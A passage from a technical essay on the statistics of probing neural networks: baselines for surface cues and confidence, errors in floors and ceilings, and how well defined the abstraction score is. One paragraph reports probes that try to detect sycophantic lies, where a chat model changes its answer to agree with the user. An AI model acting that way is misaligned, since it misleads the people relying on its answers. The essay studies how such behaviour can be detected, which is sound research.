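A conditional gain still has no fixed scale, because it can't exceed the headroom, which can change. In the meta-analysis experiment, which used linear probes throughout, the gain for $\log S_1$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31 under the shift. The estimated headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 both times. The gain alone would have suggested that the representation had become about half as informative.

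With ideal predictors, this conditional version of $U$ is never lower than the ordinary one. The difference is the information about the target that $O$ contains but the network discarded. For Othello, the two versions agree. Adding the activations to the record of disc placements lowers a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001 for black and white, and raises it by 0.180 for "mine" and "yours".

### Subtracting surface cues

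Many recent studies use a simpler rule. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both always guessing the most common class and a classifier that takes the question as input. It reports the margin over the stronger baseline in percentage points. The probe's score comes from its best layer, which slightly favours the probe.

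Researchers can also choose test items whose surface cues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that classify the capabilities a query requires along three axes. On 220 deceptive queries, probes on Llama-3.1-8B got all three axes right 60% of the time, while three text-based classifiers did so 36% to 39% of the time. The standard error of each score is only about 3 points.

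A probe can beat a text classifier on average even if the text alone is enough to identify some categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses probes to identify what a reasoning step does. The probes beat text classifiers overall in all three models, but the text classifier did slightly better on decomposition (splitting a problem into parts), for which models use stock phrases.

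The problem is most serious when the two classes come from different sources. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studied probes for detecting whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The probe learns to separate suspect items from items the model hasn't seen, and excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a baseline that uses surface features. In the WikiMIA dataset, the seen passages are older than the unseen ones, so they differ in topic and style. Braun's baseline reached an accuracy of 0.855 there using token embeddings, character sequences, simple text statistics and another model's predictions. A probe could match that without detecting any memorisation. When both sets came from the same collection of documents, the baseline scored between 0.490 and 0.521.

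### Subtracting output confidence

A similar correction uses the model's output instead of its input. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) trained probes to predict a language model's loss on the next token, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Confident predictions usually have a low loss, so a probe could score well by detecting only confidence. Such a probe would be useless for catching confident errors, and anyone with access to the output can already see the model's confidence.

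Carmichael therefore measured the partial correlation between probe score and loss, which is what remains after removing the part of each that confidence predicts. For a probe score $s$, loss $\ell$ and one control $c$, it is

$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell}-\rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}.$$

If the score and the loss correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at −0.6 with confidence, their partial correlation controlling for confidence is $(0.5-0.36)/0.64 = 0.22$.

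In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the highest next-token probability and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%. The output also accounted for part of the remaining correlation in GPT-2. Adding a control for the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, lowered the correlation to 0.211. Replacing the entropy control with a small network trained to predict the loss from the final layer gave a correlation of 0.140.

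Controlling for the model's confidence is appropriate in monitoring, where we want to know what a probe adds to information we already have. It would be too strict for testing whether the model represents its own uncertainty. A model might estimate its uncertainty and use that estimate to set its confidence, in which case controlling for confidence would remove much of what we were looking for.

### Who chooses the restricted input?

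The researcher chooses how to describe the input, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Garg tried three nested descriptions of an Othello game. The first gives only the move number and the square's position, the second adds information about the last few moves, and the third adds who placed each disc. With each added level of detail, the floor for black and white rises, from 0.62 to 0.66 to 0.80, and the linear probe's $U$ falls, from 0.33 to 0.24 to −0.30. In a chemistry experiment, by contrast, four increasingly detailed descriptions of a molecule gave $U$ between 0.69 and 0.71 for one of the target energies. Garg recommends choosing the description before looking at any probe scores, and reporting results for a nested series when no single choice is clearly right.

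The places data also allow a more demanding baseline. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which encode how words co-occur and don't depend on context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for a historical figure's year of death. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries did much better, matching the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death.

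A probe that beats the spelling floor is evidence that the model learned something about places that their names don't reveal. To show that the model has more than a store of word associations, the probe must also beat the static vectors. The Wikipedia vectors are an especially hard test because someone has already worked out which "Dallas" is meant, whereas the language model has to infer this itself. Matching them weakens the case for an internal map, though the model may still contain knowledge of geography, since the vectors contain a lot of it too. Barenholtz found that the transformers' advantage over word vectors lay mostly in getting the country or century right, and that every representation ordered items poorly within a country or century.

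A probe can still rely on word associations when the text avoids obvious keywords. Barenholtz also tested stories written to convey an emotion without naming it, and static vectors distinguished each of twelve emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

### Errors in the floor and the ceiling

Real floors and ceilings are estimates. If the probe's R² is correct but the estimated floor and ceiling are off by small amounts $\delta_O$ and $\delta_I$, then $U$ changes by about

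$$-\frac{(1-U)\,\delta_O + U\,\delta_I}{\Delta}.$$

When $U$ is between 0 and 1, underestimating either the floor or the ceiling therefore inflates it. $U$ is more sensitive to errors in the floor when it is low and to errors in the ceiling when it is high.

A floor can be too low because the text classifier had too little training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A language model has already learned which words go together, so a probe may need far fewer labels than the text classifier. When labels are few, part of the gap between their scores comes from this earlier learning.

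Adding features to the baseline can also lower its score by making it overfit. Braun simulated data with surface differences but no memorisation. Increasing the number of baseline features from 96 to 1,200 reduced the baseline's accuracy from 0.652 to 0.570. A test based on the largest excess separability across all layers wrongly detected memorisation 3% of the time with 96 features and 99% of the time with 1,200.

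The meta-analysis experiment shows how a ceiling that is too low inflates $U$. The exact ceiling for $\log S_1$ on the original data is 0.82, but a linear predictor given the full input reaches only 0.63. With 0.63 as the ceiling, a linear probe with an R² of 0.60 has a $U$ of 0.95, so the representation looks almost perfect. Setting the ceiling to 1, as Garg does for text, lowers any positive $U$. The text floors are probably too low, so the two errors partly cancel, and Garg treats these values of $U$ as approximate.

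Subtracting a floor also adds the floor's sampling error to the result. Braun's final method compares accuracy between layers, which cancels any constant baseline. Because surface cues can be easier to read at some layers than at others, the method also subtracts a separate baseline for each layer, estimated from a random split of the unseen items. On models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, one of four tests gave p = 0.0075, but this p-value treated the baseline as exact. When Braun repeated the split with different random seeds, the correction varied more than the permuted scores used for the test, and including that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

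## When is an abstraction score well defined?

The baselines so far test whether a probe can read a variable from a network's activations. A probe can beat all of them in two contexts even if the network encodes the variable differently in each. The abstraction score compares the two encodings by taking the cosine similarity between the variable's concept directions in each context. But the score can be 0.05 even when the underlying directions are perfectly parallel, and pure noise can produce a score of 0.5.

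### One concept in two contexts

Yang and colleagues use objects that are square or circular and red or blue. Averaging a layer's activations over each class gives four means, so shape has one direction among red objects and another among blue ones:

$$u_{\text{red}} = \mu_{\text{red square}} - \mu_{\text{red circle}}, \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = \mu_{\text{blue square}} - \mu_{\text{blue circle}}.$$

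The abstraction score of shape is

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}.$$

The abstraction score $\alpha$ is 1 when the directions are parallel, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, define a linear representation using counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept. Every such pair must differ by a positive multiple of the same vector, so opposite directions don't qualify even though they lie on the same line. Yang and colleagues show that this definition is the case $\alpha = 1$.

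To see what lowers α, code square as $s=1$ and circle as $s=-1$, and red as $c=1$ and blue as $c=-1$. We can write any four class means as

$$\mu_{s,c} = m_0 + s\,m_S + c\,m_C + sc\,m_{SC}.$$

Subtracting gives $u_{\text{red}} = 2(m_S + m_{SC})$ and $u_{\text{blue}} = 2(m_S - m_{SC})$. The effect of colour itself, $m_C$, cancels out. If $m_S$ and $m_{SC}$ are orthogonal, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert m_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert m_S\rVert^2}.$$

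For example, if $m_S = (1,0)$ and $m_{SC} = (0,0.5)$, the two directions are $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, so $\nu = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.6$.

Yang and colleagues call $m_{SC}$ "noise", but it is the interaction (XOR) between shape and colour, not sampling error, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of a truth probe that fell to chance on negated statements, the XOR signal was as strong as the truth signal, so α was 0.

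The formula fails if the two parts aren't orthogonal. With $m_{SC} = (0.5, 0)$, the directions are $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so α is 1 although ν is still 0.25. The network then encodes shape three times as strongly in red objects as in blue ones, a difference that α doesn't measure.

### Parallelism in monkeys

The score comes from neuroscience, where it is called the parallelism score. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct action and the reward depended on the image and on a hidden context, which switched without warning. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split these into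 two groups of four. Three of these splits are by context, reward and correct action.

For each split, Bernardi and colleagues computed two measures of abstraction:

- **Cross-condition generalisation** is a form of transfer accuracy. They trained a linear decoder on some conditions, such as the rewarded trials of both contexts, and tested it on the others. They averaged the result over all ways of choosing the training conditions.
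- **The parallelism score** compares the directions between paired conditions, one from each group. There are 24 ways to pair four conditions with four others, and they reported the highest score. Taking a maximum inflates the score, so its noise floor is above zero.

They shuffled the data to get a null for parallelism, but for transfer they used a geometric random model, which puts the conditions at random locations. With enough neurons, a decoder can still separate random locations in almost any way, but there is no reason for it to generalise to new conditions. This null therefore removes the shared encoding but keeps the information.

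Transfer accuracy differed even where decoding accuracy was similar. In one prefrontal area, after the image appeared, a decoder could read context with about 90% accuracy, but transfer was at chance. In the other prefrontal area, just before the image appeared, decoding was about as accurate and transfer reached about 80%.

Bernardi and colleagues also tested the measures on a small network that they had trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders could read all 35 splits of the digits from its last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two trained splits had transfer and parallelism scores above their nulls, so both measures distinguished the trained variables from the other splits, which decoding accuracy couldn't do.

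The evidence linking abstraction to behaviour is weaker, and it doesn't show that abstraction predicts errors better than decodability does. Transfer for context was significantly lower on trials where the monkeys made errors, while decoding accuracy wasn't. But in the two prefrontal areas the drops were about the same size (0.069 and 0.065 for transfer, 0.063 and 0.053 for decoding), and the decoding estimates were noisier.

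More recent work has also found that abstraction can change while readability stays the same. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, the correlation between neurons' shape selectivity in two sets of stimuli rose from 0.15 to 0.48 as monkeys learned a task, but ordinary shape decoding didn't change. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) extends the parallelism score to variables with more than two values.

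### From alignment to transfer

Suppose we train a shape probe on red objects, using $u_{\text{red}}$ as its weights, and test it on blue ones. Along this direction, the means of the blue squares and blue circles are $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert\alpha$ apart. If the blue activations are normally distributed around their means with standard deviation σ along the probe, and we put the threshold halfway between the means, the error rate is

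$$P_{\text{error}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Yang and colleagues derive this formula, and it closely matched the transfer error of a small ReLU network that they trained on synthetic data.

| α | Error when $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert = 2\sigma$ | Error when $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert = 8\sigma$ |
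|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 69% | 98% |

An abstraction score of α = 0.5 can occur with poor or excellent transfer, depending on how far apart the classes are, so high transfer accuracy doesn't show that α is close to 1.

A high α doesn't guarantee good transfer either, because the formula puts the threshold at the midpoint of the blue means, while the probe uses the threshold it learned on red objects. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, and being blue shifts every activation by 3 along the shape direction. The probe then puts nearly all blue objects in the same class, and its error is 49%. Its AUROC is still 0.92, since a constant shift doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC is the better measure of transfer to report next to α.

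A shift can pull accuracy down to 50% but not below it if the classes are balanced and equally spread out. Accuracy well below 50% means the direction has reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports an example from people playing a game with prey on a screen. A decoder trained to tell left from right using the player's own position scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the player had chosen and 0.32 on the position of the other prey. Both scores were far outside the shuffled-label null.

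### The sampling floor

In practice we have to estimate each class mean from n examples. If the examples in a class vary independently in each of d dimensions, with variance $s^2$, the estimated mean has an error of variance $s^2/n$ in each dimension. The difference between two estimated means then has an error of variance $2s^2/n$ in each dimension, so over all d dimensions its error vector has an expected squared length of $2ds^2/n$.

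The errors in the red and blue directions are independent, so on average they don't change the dot product in the numerator of α. But they make both vectors longer, which increases the denominator. If both true directions have length $\lVert u\rVert$, the measured score is about

$$\hat\alpha \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + \dfrac{2ds^2}{n\lVert u\rVert^2}}.$$

For perfectly parallel directions with $d = 4{,}096$, $s = 1$ and $\lVert u\rVert = 2$, this gives:

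| Examples per class | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 |
| 40,000 | 0.95 |

With 100 examples per class, the error vector has a length of about 9 and the true direction a length of 2, so most of what we measure is error. If the network didn't encode shape at all, the score would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.016$. Even if abstraction were perfect, the measured score would be only three standard deviations above noise.

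Sampling error adds $ds^2/4n$ to the estimates of both $\lVert m_S\rVert^2$ and $\lVert m_{SC}\rVert^2$ in the earlier formula. With 100 examples per class, this adds 10.24 to their true values of 1 and 0, so the estimate of ν is 0.91 even though shape and colour don't interact here.

The shrinkage also makes it hard to compare layers. With 1,000 examples per class, a layer where $\lVert u\rVert = 2$ scores 0.33 and a layer where $\lVert u\rVert = 4$ scores 0.66, even if the directions are parallel in both. A rise in α with depth could therefore just mean that later layers separate the classes better.

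Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The formula still works if we replace $ds^2$ with the sum of the variances in all directions, but the scatter is larger than $1/\sqrt d$. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for 8,192-dimensional activations. Noise spread evenly over 100 dimensions would scatter the score by 0.1, about nine times as much as noise spread evenly over all 8,192. We can measure the scatter by repeatedly shuffling the shape labels within each colour and recomputing α.

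### Correcting for sampling error

Shuffling the labels tests whether α is above zero. To claim that a network encodes shape differently in red and blue objects, we need to show that α is below 1, so the null should be the score that parallel directions would get with the same amount of data.

Splitting the data provides this. We randomly divide each of the four classes into halves and estimate the shape directions from each half. The two red estimates have the same true direction, so their similarity, $r_{\text{red}}$, falls short of 1 only because of sampling error. We compute $r_{\text{blue}}$ in the same way. If $c$ is the average similarity between a red estimate and a blue estimate from different halves, the corrected score is

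$$\alpha_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{r_{\text{red}}\,r_{\text{blue}}}}.$$

With 10,000 examples per class in the example above, each half has 5,000, and both $r_{\text{red}}$ and $r_{\text{blue}}$ are about 0.71. If the true directions are parallel, $c$ is about 0.71 and the corrected score is 1. If the true α is 0.5, $c$ is about 0.35 and the corrected score is 0.5.

With 100 examples per class, the correction fails because $r_{\text{red}}$ has an expected value of only 0.024, with a scatter of 0.016. Dividing by such an uncertain number can give almost any result, and if one of the two similarities is negative, the square root isn't a real number. Averaging over many random splits helps only a little, because the splits all reuse the same examples. If a context has no concept direction, α is undefined, much as a normalised probe score is undefined without headroom.

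The correction also assumes that the halves have independent errors. If paraphrases of one fact are in both halves, the errors are positively correlated, so $r_{\text{red}}$ and $r_{\text{blue}}$ are too high and the corrected score is too low. Related examples in different contexts, such as a plain and a negated statement about the same city, can raise $c$ instead. To avoid both problems, we can split by fact or city, keeping all examples about each one in the same half.

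### Directions that share a class mean

Shape and colour give four separate class means, but many comparisons use only three. For instance, someone might subtract the mean activation for harmless prompts from the means for two kinds of harmful prompt. Call the estimated means $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $C$ is the shared one, and suppose that the true means are identical. Each estimate has an independent error with expected squared length $e^2$. Since $A-C$ and $B-C$ contain the same error from $C$, we get

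$$\cos(A-C,\;B-C) \approx \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{2e^2}\,\sqrt{2e^2}} = 0.5.$$

Noise alone thus gives an abstraction score of about 0.5. Adding more examples per class doesn't change this, because $e^2$ cancels. If we reverse the subtraction in one context and compare $A-C$ with $C-B$, we get −0.5.

Estimating $C$ from different examples for each direction removes this error, but not a similar effect in the true means. If the means of three unrelated categories are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between $A-C$ and $B-C$ is 60° and the cosine is again 0.5. A suitable null replaces $B$ with an unrelated category and keeps $C$ the same.

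### Dependence on coordinates

Even with exact class means, α depends on the coordinates of activation space. Suppose the two shape directions are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so $\alpha = 0$. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 0.1, they become $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$, and

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - 0.01}{1 + 0.01} = 0.98.$$

Multiplying by 10 instead gives −0.98. If the next layer multiplies activations by a weight matrix, we can adjust that matrix to undo the scaling without changing the network's output.

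An invertible linear map can give two non-parallel directions any angle strictly between 0° and 180°, but it keeps parallel directions parallel. So a score of $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = -1$ stays the same in all coordinates, while values in between are meaningful only relative to particular coordinates.

Cain (2026) demonstrated the effect in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* by inserting an invertible map into trained image classifiers and its inverse into their final layers. The predictions didn't change, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in a small network for photographs. These figures depend on how strongly the map stretches the space.

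A trained model has one particular set of weights, which is a better reason to ignore other possible coordinates in some parts of a transformer than in others. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. As Yao and colleagues point out, we can apply any invertible map to the queries and compensate in the keys without changing the model's output. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use, allow fewer maps, but still enough to change angles. A cosine between two query directions therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

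This freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out comparing angles there. The normalisation steps also use the ordinary length of the residual vector, so stretching one axis would usually change the output. I think this makes the plain cosine defensible in the residual stream of a single model, though it doesn't show that later layers treat all directions equally.

Comparisons between models are harder to justify. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that if two models with linear readouts give identical outputs, an invertible affine map relates their final-layer activations, as long as the activations and readout vectors span the space. Any invertible affine map is possible, so two models that behave identically can have different abstraction scores.

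### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to replace the ordinary dot product with one that adapts to the coordinates. Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, based on the unembedding vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next token. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and language can. The inner product must make the output directions of such concepts orthogonal, a condition that *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates. In practice, researchers use

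$$\langle g, g'\rangle_C = g^\top \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} g',$$

where $\Sigma_\gamma$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary.

This formula applies to directions between unembedding vectors. For directions $v$ and $v'$ between final-layer activations, the matching inner product is $v^\top\Sigma_\gamma v'$. Adding $v$ to an activation changes the score of token $y$ by $v\cdot\gamma(y)$, where $\gamma(y)$ is the token's unembedding vector. The causal cosine is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that the two directions produce. If moving from male to female raises and lowers the scores of the same tokens in both contexts, the causal cosine is high whichever coordinates are used.

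Park and colleagues tested this on concepts such as gender, English-to-French translation, and the relation between a country and its capital. Lee and colleagues report in their survey that the directions were orthogonal under this inner product when the concepts were causally separable. Conversely, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats a near-zero inner product as a sign that two concepts are separable. That inference depends on the choice of $\Sigma_\gamma$, which weights rare and common tokens equally. The interpretation in terms of token scores also applies only at the final layer, because earlier activations pass through more nonlinear layers before the model computes token scores.

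For probe weights, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) recommend a different measure in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the activations in the test context, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The score is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. Directions in which the activations barely vary have little effect on the outputs, and therefore on the score. Concept directions transform differently from probe weights, so the matching formula for them uses $\Sigma^{-1}$.

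Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another, and used each measure to predict the transfer AUROC. The R² of a straight-line fit was:

| Model and datasets | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
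| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

They also explain why the fit is so good. Let $t$ be the distance between the two test classes along the transferred probe, in standard deviations. With balanced classes and normally distributed outputs, AUROC is $\Phi(t/\sqrt2)$. If the reference probe, which is trained on the test context, separates its classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to $t/\sqrt{4+t^2}$. At $t=1$ the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine is about 0.45, and at $t=2$ they are 0.92 and 0.71. The two curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

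$t/\sqrt{4+t^2}$ is also the correlation between the transferred probe's output and the true labels. If the reference probe is almost always right, its outputs closely follow the labels, so comparing the transferred probe with it amounts to measuring the transferred probe's performance. The high R² therefore isn't independent geometric evidence for why a probe transfers. The measure also doesn't save any labelling, because training the reference probe takes labelled data from the test context. The straight-line fit is worse when the reference probe is a difference of means (R² = 0.79) or when the classes are very unequal (0.84, in simulations).

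The version with $\Sigma^{-1}$ has a further problem, because inverting a covariance matrix takes many examples. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses it to compare two directions in a 3-billion-parameter model, and reports values from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30. It estimates each covariance matrix from 600 activations and adds 0.001 to every diagonal entry to make it invertible. Models of that size usually have more than 600 dimensions, so there are directions in which the 600 activations don't vary. The estimated variance in those directions is just the added 0.001, which becomes a weight of 1,000 when inverted. If the concept directions extend outside the span of the 600 activations, this constant could largely determine the score. The constant also makes the score depend on the coordinates again.

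If an affine map changes the activations, an unpenalised linear probe can give exactly the same outputs with different weights, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that the only probe families of limited size with this property are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes being those of degree 1. Probes restricted to a few neurons lack this property. Difference-of-means probes also lack it, so the transfer error in Yang and colleagues' formula depends on the coordinates, as α does. Penalising large weights also makes a probe depend somewhat on the coordinates.

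Researchers haven't settled on an inner product. *How to track your tangent space* (2026), for example, includes a preliminary comparison of a Mahalanobis geometry with a Fisher metric. Until there is a standard, it seems reasonable to compute α with at least two inner products and to be wary of any conclusion that holds for only one.

### Changes during training

Yang and colleagues derive how α should change as a network learns, in a linear network with one hidden layer. Each component of the class structure, such as shape or the interaction between shape and colour, grows separately, at a rate that depends on its strength in both the inputs and the training targets. Let $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ be the ratio ν for the inputs and the targets. After long training,

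$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

One simulation used $\nu_x = 0.39$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, which correspond to abstraction scores of 0.44 in the inputs and 0.85 in the targets. The final score was 0.70. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is 0 and α reaches 1 regardless of the inputs. Next-word prediction need not have this effect, because its targets can contain interactions.

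The score can also overshoot its final value during training. When the initial weights are small, each component grows exponentially at first. If shape is stronger in the data than the interaction, it grows faster, so α climbs towards 1. Then the growth of shape slows, the interaction catches up, and α falls. The smaller the initial weights, the closer α gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. A network that looks perfectly abstract at one checkpoint may therefore become less abstract with more training.

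The theory assumes that the network's output layer is always optimal for the current hidden layer. When Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, the abstraction scores differed early on and became similar later. The assumption is therefore least accurate early in training, when the overshoot, the theory's most surprising prediction, should occur. But they found a non-monotonic trajectory in an ordinarily trained convolutional network, where α levelled off well below 1. In small residual networks, larger initial weights led to a lower maximum score, as predicted.

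Later stages of training can change alignment as well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether probes trained on factual and other kinds of truth could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions, where the probe directions were also less similar.

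### Depth and nonlinearity

For a linear network with $L$ hidden layers, the theory says that the last layer's ratio ends up at

$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

With the same inputs and targets as before, four hidden layers raise the final α from 0.70 to 0.80, and α approaches 0.85, the score of the targets, in very deep networks. Depth raises α only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In the residual networks, α rose with the number of layers and from early layers to late ones.

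Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques when they compared an earlier area, V4, with a later one, IT. They used pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they have limbs and whether they are natural. The abstraction scores of both concepts were about 0.68 higher in IT. The analysis used the same number of recording sites in each area and included a split-half cosine and a permutation null. Transfer accuracy was 0.60 and 0.66 in IT and 0.37 and 0.39 in V4, so V4 may encode these concepts in opposite directions in the two contexts. With only four categories, other differences between them could also affect the result.

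Nonlinearities have the opposite effect. For infinitely wide layers that satisfy the theory's symmetry assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that the error function and ReLU (including leaky ReLU) either bring α closer to zero or leave it unchanged. With ReLU, α also depends more on the inputs. When the targets have no interaction, α always reaches 1 in a linear network, but with ReLU it does so only if $\nu_x \le 1$.

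To test the effect of nonlinearity in two large pretrained models, the researchers replaced the GELU in one MLP with a linear function and measured the abstraction score α just after that block. In DINOv3, a vision model with 24 blocks, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in every block. In Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, the test covered 18 concepts, such as the change from English to Spanish, each with 80 pairs of words. Making the last block's MLP linear raised the score for all 18 concepts, and the average rose from 0.207 to 0.242.

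The practical benefit was small. Average probe accuracy on unseen word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Each test had 80 words, so this is less than one extra correct answer per concept. English was one of the two languages in 15 of the 18 concepts, so the results aren't independent.

The Gemma experiment also shows how much α depends on what counts as a context. The score was the average cosine between the difference vectors of individual word pairs, so each pair was a separate context. A single word always produces the same activation, so the low score of 0.207 reflects real differences between words and not sampling error. Averaging 40 word pairs in each of two groups would give a score of about 0.91 from the same activations, if the differences specific to each word pair are unrelated and the vectors have similar lengths.

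### Conditions for a meaningful score

An abstraction score is much easier to interpret if:

1. The researchers say what counts as a context and how many examples or items they averaged in each.
2. The two directions don't share a class mean, or the null shares one in the same way.
3. The split-half similarity in each context is several times its scatter, with related examples kept in the same half.
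4. The null fits the claim. Shuffled labels test whether α is above 0, and the split-half similarity tests whether it is below 1.
5. The activations come from a site where angles are meaningful, such as the residual stream but not an attention head's queries or keys.
6. The conclusion holds under more than one inner product, unless the claim is only that the directions are exactly parallel or opposite.
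7. Comparisons between layers, checkpoints or models correct for sampling error separately in each.
8. Transfer AUROC appears next to α, because neither determines the other.

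## Does a model use what a probe can read?

A truth probe that beats every noise floor described so far, and whose direction is the same in every context, does not by itself show that the model uses truth to choose its answers. People who infer that it does usually argue that training shapes a network only through its output, so a clearly readable variable must be helping to produce that output.

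A probe's score can't establish whether the model uses the variable that the probe reads. The score of a probe at layer 12 depends only on the first 12 layers, so we could replace all the later layers without changing it. Whether the model uses the variable after layer 12 depends on those later layers.

### How a readable variable can go unused

Suppose a model decides whether a film review is positive. Its activation $h$ at some layer has three coordinates, and the later layers compute the answer as $v\cdot h$ with $v = (4,0,0)$, so they ignore the second and third coordinates. If we add a small multiple $\epsilon w$ of a probe's weights $w$ to the activation, the probe's output changes by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the model's output changes by $\epsilon\, v\cdot w$. We fit $w$ to the labels without using $v$, so an accurate probe can have $v\cdot w = 0$.

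A variable could be readable in this model but unused because:

- **It correlates with a variable that the model uses.** Say the first coordinate encodes sentiment, and 95% of reviews recommend the film exactly when the sentiment is positive. A probe for recommendations can then score 95% by reading sentiment.
- **The network carries it forward from the input.** The second coordinate might encode tense. Word embeddings contain information about tense, which can stay in the residual stream even if no layer ever reads it.
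- **It is a by-product of another computation.** The third coordinate might count the word "not", which an earlier layer needed to work out the sentiment. Nothing reads the count after that.

Intervening exposes the last two cases, because changing the second or third coordinate doesn't change the output. Changing the first coordinate does, so someone who had labelled it "recommendation" would wrongly conclude that the model uses recommendations. To find the mistake, we'd need reviews that recommend a film the reviewer disliked. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, gives a similar example. If a red mug was the only target object in the training data, a probe for the target's position may just locate the red mug.

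### Variables that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy gave an early demonstration in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this dataset, so it can't help a model choose between the answers.

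They trained sentence encoders on these pairs, froze them, and trained probes for tense on a separate set of sentences in both tenses. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample of the original pairs. They repeated the experiment with sentences whose subjects, or whose objects, were all singular. For one of the recurrent encoders, the probes' accuracies in per cent were:

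| Property | Property varied in training | Property was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Chance was 50%. The probes couldn't have memorised the relevant words, because the test sentences used different ones.

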